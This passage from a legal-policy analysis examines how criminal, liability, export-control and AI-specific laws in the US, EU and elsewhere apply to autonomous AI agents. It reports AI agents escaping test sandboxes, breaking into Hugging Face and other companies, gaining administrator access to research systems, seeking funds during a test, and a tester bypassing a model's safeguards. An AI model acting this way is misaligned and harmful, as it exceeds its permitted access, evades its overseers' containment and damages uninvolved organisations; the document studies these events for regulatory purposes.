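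Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair, but the distinction makes little difference to the organisations the agents broke into.

### Computer crime without a criminal

If a person had done what these agents did, prosecutors would have a straightforward case. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information. But OpenAI says that no human directed the agents' actions, and Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point out in *AI Gone Rogue* that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. They think one provision might still apply because it covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". A company that turns off a capable model's safeguards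 and leaves it a route to the internet could be acting recklessly by disregarding a known risk.

Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the access itself must be intentional. Cohen and colleagues cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which a court upheld Morris's conviction after his self-copying program spread across university and military computers without further direction from him. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI was trying to keep its agents in. The comparison would be much closer if a company knew its agents were getting out and let the tests continue, so what OpenAI's staff understood in May and early July could matter a good deal.

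Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also predates autonomous agents. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, identifies a possible gap in the law over whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system should be a crime.

Negligence fits these facts better because it doesn't require intent. OpenAI can hardly claim that the hacking was unforeseeable, since it was testing the models' ability to hack. Lior told Axios that courts don't always need to understand a system's inner workings to find fault. For example, they can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026).

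The standard of care for developers is still unsettled. Many American courts also restrict negligence claims between strangers for purely financial loss, so Hugging Face might have to argue about whether it can recover the cost of rebuilding its systems. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, so more evidence may emerge.

### The EU's inquiries and the research exemption

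The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce their models' risks, and it applies without proof of intent or injury. Those duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2, 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The break-ins happened before that date, which may give the companies an argument against fines.

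OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Commission documents. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office had found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The questions put to leading developers include whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission also wants to know whether the agents broke into any organisations based in the EU.

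The main legal obstacle is the Act's research exemption, which covers research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market, and models developed and used solely for scientific research. Some lawyers say the incidents fall under this exemption because they happened during tests. Their argument is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which the company never meant to sell. It is weaker for a model that a company also offers to customers, because the duty to manage that model's risks doesn't obviously stop when the company's own staff use it.

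The exemption has limits. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns researchers inside and outside the EU not to assume that it protects them. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains in a discussion of medical AI. An agent that attacks a real company is acting in the real world in the ordinary sense, but the Act defines real-world testing as testing that a company carries out to gather data. The Commission would therefore have to persuade a court that a laboratory test can become a real-world test by accident.

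Bloomberg's sources described another theory, that the incidents show a failure to assess risk during internal research. This is the better argument, since risk assessment is meant to find problems before they reach anyone else. But if the court reads the exemption broadly, a model will get the least oversight when its developer knows least about it. Other reporting duties may not fill the gap. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* found that California's new frontier AI law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

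### How export controls became an off switch

A model sold for office work may also be able to find unknown flaws in software. Criminal law punishes people who misuse this ability, but no sector regulator approves the ability itself. In June 2026, however, the US Commerce Department applied an existing law to this ability.

On June 2, a presidential order created a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026). On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew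 both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Reuters reported in the Miami Herald that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' views of a method a tester had found for bypassing Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said the method could produce a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

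Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the Commerce Department's letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let it require a company to get a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. It can do so by letter, without public consultation.

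It is unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an "export". The clearest case of an export would be sending a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, abroad. But a customer who uses Fable over the internet receives only its answers, and the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using the rule on military intelligence users, which is tied to particular countries, to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

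Rozenshtein considers the department's authority plausible but doubts that remote use is an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. Such a challenge is harder to win than the laboratories' case against the FDA, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. Courts therefore have less power over export controls, the field where existing law has been stretched furthest.

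On June 26 the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Critics call the arrangement licensing without a licensing law. A developer can decline the voluntary review, but it now knows that the government may shut down its product a few days after launch. OpenAI gave its next models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. The Center for American Progress therefore describes the framework as "voluntary" in name only. Conner (2026) observes in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in October and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. The advocacy group Protect Democracy had already sued for information about it (Allen, 2026,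 *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The head of export controls told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the action against Anthropic and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

The critics are right that this works much like a licence, but a licensing statute would normally say what an applicant has to prove and how it can appeal. The episode shows that a determined government can find legal authority to control a dangerous capability. But export law concerns foreign access, so it would not protect an American hospital from an American criminal. Export law also did little to control OpenAI's research model, whose agents were getting around the company's internal controls that same month.

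### Models that anyone can download

The Commerce Department could act within hours because Anthropic ran the models on its own servers. Some developers instead publish the weights, which anyone can then copy, change and run. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that these developers lose control, and that export controls then work only at certain chokepoints. A government could still regulate companies that rent out the powerful computers needed to run a large model, but this becomes less effective as smaller models improve.

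Most duties in existing law assume that the supplier can act after release. A manufacturer can recall a car, and a deployer can update a household assistant that starts giving wrong doses. The developer of a downloadable model can publish a safer version, but it can't delete the copies people already have, and those people can remove its safeguards. In the United States, Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate these models. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to match its July agents' abilities soon.

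### Agents that nobody can trace

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16 without knowing whose models were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own on July 21. Cameron notes in *The five-day gap* that until then, Hugging Face believed criminals were attacking it. It learned the truth because OpenAI investigated its own agents and told Hugging Face what it found. A criminal running a downloaded model on computers rented under a false name would not have done so.

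Every legal claim needs a defendant, but an AI agent may have no known operator. Police already often fail to trace human hackers, but an agent could also keep going after its operator lost interest or lost control. It would need money to pay for computing, and one of Anthropic's models did try, unsuccessfully, to obtain funds for a phone number during a test. Courts can't solve this problem by reading the word "person" more broadly, because an agent has no assets to seize. Rules that require computing companies to know their customers would help more.

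### Harm that no victim can prove

Suppose criminals commit 100,000 successful frauds a year, and the release of a capable AI model causes another 10,000. If nothing distinguishes those 10,000 from the rest, each victim can show only a 9% chance (10,000 out of 110,000) that the model contributed to her loss. That falls short of the more-likely-than-not standard, so all 110,000 claims against the developer would fail, even if it had been careless.

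Courts have occasionally relaxed the rules on causation. In 1980, California's highest court let women injured by a drug their mothers had taken sue its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares, because the women couldn't identify which company had made the pills. Those women could still prove that the drug had injured them, whereas the fraud victims can't prove that the model had anything to do with their losses. Causation is also hard to prove when chatbots gradually shift political opinion, and no court would know how to value that harm. Consumer regulators can act on average effects, but mainly when a company has mistreated its own customers.

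### Why liability deters large harms poorly

Even if victims can prove their case, a company can't pay more than it has. Take a company worth $10 billion that runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year, or 1% of the total. If a safety measure costing $50 million a year would remove the risk, society would gain a net $950 million a year but the company would lose $40 million, so a company that considers only its own finances won't buy it.

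Larger companies have more to lose. A company worth $500 billion would bear half the expected cost in this example, so the problem is worst for a small developer with a very capable model. The same problem arises for any company if the possible harm is large enough, and after a severe enough disaster there might be no working courts to award compensation.

Compulsory insurance is one proposed remedy. If the law made the $10 billion company carry $50 billion of cover, the fair premium would be about $50 million a year, before the insurer's costs. The same safety measure would then save the company $60 million, made up of the premium and its own $10 million of risk, so it would be worth buying. This works only if the insurer can tell that the measure reduces the risk, which is hard for an event that has never happened. The $60 billion available from the company and its insurer would also pay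 for only 6% of the damage. The United States has long required insurance for nuclear power stations, but it caps the industry's liability for an accident at roughly $16 billion.

Insurers are trying to limit their exposure to AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for some professional and directors' policies. After the July incident the law firm Vorys advised companies to look for gaps in their cyber, professional and directors' cover. These exclusions also affect ordinary claims. If the household assistant's deployer is a small company without cover, the parent could win her case over the wrong dose and still not collect the hospital costs.

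Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed punitive damages for near misses, meaning small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. The court would add a sum for the catastrophe that was avoided, because the company could not have paid for it. In the example, $990 million of expected damage a year goes unpaid. If the same carelessness causes one near miss a year on average, each award would have to include an extra $990 million. If it causes only one every ten years, the extra sum would be $9.9 billion, almost the company's entire value.

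The break-in at Hugging Face is the kind of case Weil has in mind, but American judges have little freedom to award such punitive damages. These usually require something worse than carelessness, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If Hugging Face proved losses of $5 million, an extra $990 million in punitive damages would be 198 times that amount. English courts award punitive damages even more rarely.

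### The most serious gaps

The most important gap is developers' internal use of their own models. The July incident caused limited damage, but the agents broke into Hugging Face and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems, and more capable models could do much worse. This gap is also hard to close by reinterpreting existing law. Most regulators' authority starts with a sale or a customer, and internal use involves neither. The research exemption is written into the EU AI Act itself, and negligence claims come only after the harm, which is too late if the damage is more than anyone could pay for.

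Downloadable models could cause equally severe harm, and new law, like existing law, would struggle to undo their release. Any effective check has to happen before the developer publishes the weights, while the model is still in internal use. Regulators can more easily address dangerous capabilities in models that stay on a company's servers, as the Commerce Department showed, though it stretched the meaning of "export" and acted without published standards.

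Untraceable agents are mainly a problem of evidence, and better records at computing companies would reduce it. These agents become much more dangerous if someone runs them on a capable downloaded model. Harm spread over many people is less likely to be catastrophic, but it may be the most common of these gaps. Courts are unlikely to close it while each victim has to prove their own case.

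## Do laws written for AI cover agents better?

The EU and several American states have passed laws specifically about AI, and Singapore has published advice about agents. Nobody has to stretch the meaning of a word like "device" or "goods" to apply these rules. They can still fail in the same ways as older laws, so the same four questions apply. In the table, "frontier" means the most capable models, and "training compute" means the amount of calculation used to train a model.

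| Rule | Trigger | Who bears the duty | Evidence | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, AI systems | A use on the high-risk list, or a role in a regulated product | Mainly the company that builds the system | Usually the company's own assessment | Fine or recall |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Selling a model, with extra duties for the largest | The developer | Test results and risk reports | Fine or restricted sales |
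| Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois | Mainly training compute and revenue | The developer | Safety framework and incident reports | Fine |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Using an agent | The organisation that uses it | None required | None |

None of these rules would get the parent her 600 dollars back. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act gives individuals no right to sue under it, so she would still depend on payment, consumer or liability law.

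### Two tracks in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them separately. A system is high-risk if it is a product that EU law already requires an outside body to assess, or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if the company that builds it intends it for a use the Act lists, such as sorting job applications or assessing creditworthiness. That company, which the Act calls the provider, must manage the risks, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it.

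The European Commission holds in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the Act's definitions already cover agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and, together with its interface, counts as an AI system. The Act's rules for models and its rules for systems can therefore both apply to the same agent, with different companies responsible for each. In the household assistant's case, the developer is responsible for the model, and the company that sells the subscriptions is responsible for the assistant as its provider.

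Developers of general-purpose models must document them and inform the companies that build on them. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of word fragments in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion word fragments takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold, while training one with twice as many parameters on the same data takes about 1.8 × 10^25, well over it.

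Connecting a model to tools doesn't change the total computation used to train it, so a company could give the smaller model a browser, a bank login and permission to run for hours without bringing it any closer to the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive, but it has to find out about the model first.

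A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet the systemic-risk duties. Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while Meta has refused to sign. Signatories must always assess four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They must also test a model as part of an agent with tools attached, not only by asking it questions. This requirement suits agents better than most older testing rules do, although developers largely choose their own methods.

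### How an agent can fall between the tracks

Paying bills and buying car seats are not on the high-risk list. If the household assistant runs on a model above the compute threshold, the developer must look for catastrophic dangers, which do not include a false invoice for 600 dollars. If it runs on a smaller model, nobody has that duty. The remaining rules are mostly a duty to tell people they are dealing with AI and a ban on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people. The ban might help the user of an AI companion, but it would not help a parent whose assistant misread an invoice.

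The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify more agents as high-risk. Suppose a company sells an office agent that "handles any task your staff can". Sorting job applications is a foreseeable use, so the Commission would treat the agent as high-risk unless the company consistently ruled out such uses. A line in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements showed the agent ranking applicants. American medical device law is almost the opposite, since it usually doesn't cover a company that never mentions medical uses.

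Adding a human reviewer wouldn't take a system out of the high-risk category. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the draft guidelines treat human oversight as something the Act requires of high-risk systems. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation of the Act.

Companies mostly classify their own systems, which is difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts tried to classify 106 uses of AI and left nearly 40% of them unresolved. That study dates from March 2023, before lawmakers had finished the Act, so the share may be lower now. Some cases involving agents are still unclear, such as whether an agent that trains a company's own staff counts as vocational education, which is on the Act's list.

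### Permissions, many hands and drifting behaviour

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act is wrong to regulate models and systems as if each were finished and had a stable level of risk, because an agent's risk depends on where it works and what it is allowed to do there. An assistant that can read a bank statement becomes far more dangerous when its user lets it make payments, even though the model and its stated purpose stay the same.

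They also describe a "many-hands problem", in which no company sees the whole risk. The firms that make an agent's tools, such as a search service or a payment connector, are usually neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, and their duties depend mostly on contracts. Responsibility for human oversight is also split. The provider of a high-risk system must design it so that a person can monitor and stop it, though stopping it can't recover money that has already left the account. Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on the business using the system to put all those oversight measures in place.

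*AI Agents Under EU Law* addresses a different problem: an agent can change after the provider has assessed it. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For example, a recruitment agent that keeps notes on which candidates managers preferred may, after six months, rank applicants differently from the version the provider tested, although nobody has changed the software. If the provider planned for this learning and assessed it, the agent is legally still the same system. Otherwise, it may need a new assessment. The paper concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

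That conclusion applies only if the drift is untraceable. The provider could save every note, rerun the same test applications each week and compare the rankings, or turn the memory off. If it can do none of these, keeping the agent out of hiring seems reasonable. The rule is harsher on a provider that rents its model, because the model's developer can change the rankings by updating it.

The paper's main practical advice is to list everything an agent does outside its own software, including the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. Under the AI Act, a customer-service agent may face little more than disclosure requirements, but it becomes high-risk if the company lets it influence credit decisions. The list would also include the permissions that Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act neglects.

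### What applies now, and who enforces it

The EU postponed most of the high-risk duties before they began. It did so in a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, gives the main dates:

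- August 2, 2026: most transparency duties began, along with the Commission's enforcement powers over model developers;
- December 2, 2026: new bans began, covering AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material;
- December 2, 2027: duties begin for systems on the high-risk list;
- August 2, 2028: duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products.

A company can therefore sell a recruitment agent in the EU for another year without meeting the high-risk requirements, though discrimination and data protection law already apply to it.

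The Commission can now demand information from model developers, test their models, restrict sales and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had only 36 staff when these powers began. METR, a private group that mainly tests how dangerous AI agents could be, employs about 30, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. They report basic pay for senior technical staff of $52,000 to $109,000 at the EU's AI Office, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at Britain's AI Security Institute. Independent experts who led the drafting of the code wanted 100 people in the Office's safety unit.

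Responsibility for enforcement is also divided. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most systems. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, the AI Office also supervises many systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. It would therefore generally supervise an agent that OpenAI built on its own model. For the household assistant, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the assistant. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2026) notes that national enforcement can start only once a country has set up its authority.

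EU officials say the AI Act's rules are adequate. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts were less sure after Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a security test. Some of their doubts concern the Act's research exemption, a problem that hiring more staff would not fix. Other weaknesses are practical, and an open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) urges the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about their computing power and test results. The Commission has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

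There is still little official guidance on agents. The Commission calls its views on them "only preliminary". In November, members of the Act's advisory forum were still discussing whether to make agents one of their topics.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. These laws regulate the companies that develop frontier models, so an agent's stated purpose matters much less. California's threshold is 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York uses the same revenue figure.

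A large developer in California must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its own models, including the chance that a model gets around human oversight, which partly closes the most serious gap in older law. But the developer writes the framework, so a company can comply easily by promising little.

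California allows 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, while New York allows 72 hours. OpenAI identified its agents as the intruders at Hugging Face on July 21, 2026. If both laws had covered the break-in and the reporting periods had started that day, OpenAI would have had until August 5 in California and July 24 in New York. Hugging Face would not have learned any sooner under either deadline whose agents had broken in.

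California's law did not cover the break-in, probably because its definition of an incident includes loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is physically injured. Lawmakers could expand the definition to include breaking into other companies' computers, which would give regulators a warning before anyone is hurt.

Illinois goes further than the other two in checking compliance. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor can establish whether a company ran the tests it promised, which a regulator cannot do by reading a published framework. Judging whether those were the right tests is harder, and there is not yet an agreed standard to audit against.

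The fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue, whereas the EU's 3% fine would be $600 million. Bad publicity, and the risk that a broken promise becomes evidence in a lawsuit, may deter such a company more than the fines do.

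Gardhouse and colleagues think focusing on the developer avoids some of the EU's classification problems, but they warn that it may miss capable agents from smaller organisations. This is a weakness because liability for very large harms also deters small companies least. The state laws do almost nothing about everyday losses. The household assistant's deployer does not train a frontier model, and one wrong dose is not legally a catastrophe, so consumer and liability law still govern that case.

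### Washington's attempts to override the states

Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. The federal government has a voluntary framework for reviewing models, but it is unpublished and so hard to compare with the state laws. The government's efforts to stop states from regulating AI have been more visible.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws his administration considered too burdensome. State AI laws still stand unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them, because an executive order can't repeal them.

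Congress now looks less likely to simply override state AI laws. Uuk notes that Democrats won both houses in November 2026, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys. The attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September also wanted state laws left in place. Companies have reason to complain that deadlines differ between states, but Congress could address this by adopting the strictest version as a national rule, rather than removing state rules without replacing them.

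### Rules written specifically for agents

Singapore published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and permissions before using it, make named people accountable for it, decide which actions need their approval, test and monitor it, and tell users what it can do. Under this approach, the household assistant's payment in June would probably have waited for the parent's approval, because money sent to a fraudster is hard to recover.

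The framework fits agents better than anything in the AI Act because it deals directly with permissions. But it is only advice, so ignoring it breaks no law, although Singapore's existing laws still apply to any harm that results. It could be specific partly because nobody can be fined for not following it.

Binding law is less specific about agents. Osmond and Jego surveyed eleven official and academic frameworks, including advice from Singapore, New Zealand and New South Wales, and found no widely adopted binding definition of agentic AI. China's 2023 measures on generative AI are binding and require some companies to pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public, but the drafters were mainly concerned with what a model produces. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, sets duties for "high-impact" uses, an approach closer to the EU's list than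 to Singapore's framework.

Osmond and Jego want lawmakers to regulate the engineering decisions that turn a model into an agent, such as the instructions it runs on, its access to other software and the barriers around it. Those decisions are a good target for a rule. But they go too far in calling an agent's intermediate steps inherently unforeseeable for the developer, who can still foresee the general kind of harm, such as a payment to the wrong person. Lawmakers don't need to settle what "agentic" means before requiring a spending limit for every agent that handles money.

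### What have the new laws cost?

The clearest problem so far is delay. The AI Act relies on technical standards to define what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight involves. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. In the Omnibus, the EU acknowledged that late standards and late national preparations had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". Companies trying to prepare bear that burden, even though it is evidence of poor implementation more than of bad rules.

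In May 2024 Colorado passed a broad law on AI used in important decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by these systems and to assess their effects. The duties were due to begin in February 2026, but legislators postponed them to June 2026, then replaced the law in May 2026 with a narrower one due to start in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and concentrates on notices, explanations and a chance for human review.

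Businesses in Colorado therefore spent two years preparing for duties that never took effect, while the people the law was meant to protect had to rely on older discrimination law. Opponents can fairly cite this as a case of legislators acting before they knew what to require. But companies also lobbied hard against the law, so the postponements don't show that its duties were impossible to meet. The law would have covered an agent that screens tenants, and requiring an assessment of such an agent before use is not unusual.

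Some of the EU AI Act's definitions have held up better than others. The Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and lawmakers added one during negotiations. The Act's definition of an AI system, which mentions "varying levels of autonomy", covers agents without amendment. The compute threshold is less durable. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability each year, an ability that took 4 × 10^25 operations in 2024 would take 10^25, the EU's threshold, in 2026 and half that in 2027. Developers would then have fewer duties for a model that is just as dangerous.

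The AI Act also overlaps with existing EU law. *AI Agents Under EU Law* lists eight other sets of EU rules that an agent may trigger, including those on personal data, cybersecurity and product liability. Under the Omnibus, the Commission can limit some of the AI Act's requirements where a product law already gives equal protection, and a high-risk system that meets the EU's main cybersecurity law for digital products can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Smaller companies also get simpler quality-management rules. These changes are sensible, but companies have to learn them in addition to the original law.

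### Old laws were late too

Defenders of AI-specific law can point out that regimes now considered reliable had similar problems early on. France adopted the EU's first Product Liability Directive in 1998, ten years after the deadline. The 1976 US medical device law was meant to require full premarket approval for high-risk devices, but in 2009 government auditors found that the FDA was still clearing some types through the less demanding 510(k) process. People judging either regime after two years might have called it a failure.

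Older rules don't necessarily age better. American bank supervisors found that their guidance on models fitted generative AI badly, so they excluded generative AI from it. Britain's 1987 liability statute probably still doesn't cover pure software. The AI Act can adapt, since the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list and change the compute threshold without new legislation. European lawmakers can also respond quickly to a specific harm, as they did with the bans that began on December 2, only a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

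This defence is a good answer to the charge that new law is uniquely clumsy, but a weaker argument for patience. Power tools changed little between 1988 and 1998, so a French consumer who waited ten years for strict liability got a rule that still fitted the product. But when the EU's duties for high-risk systems begin in December 2027, more than six years after the first proposal, companies will be selling agents that nobody had built when lawmakers wrote the list.
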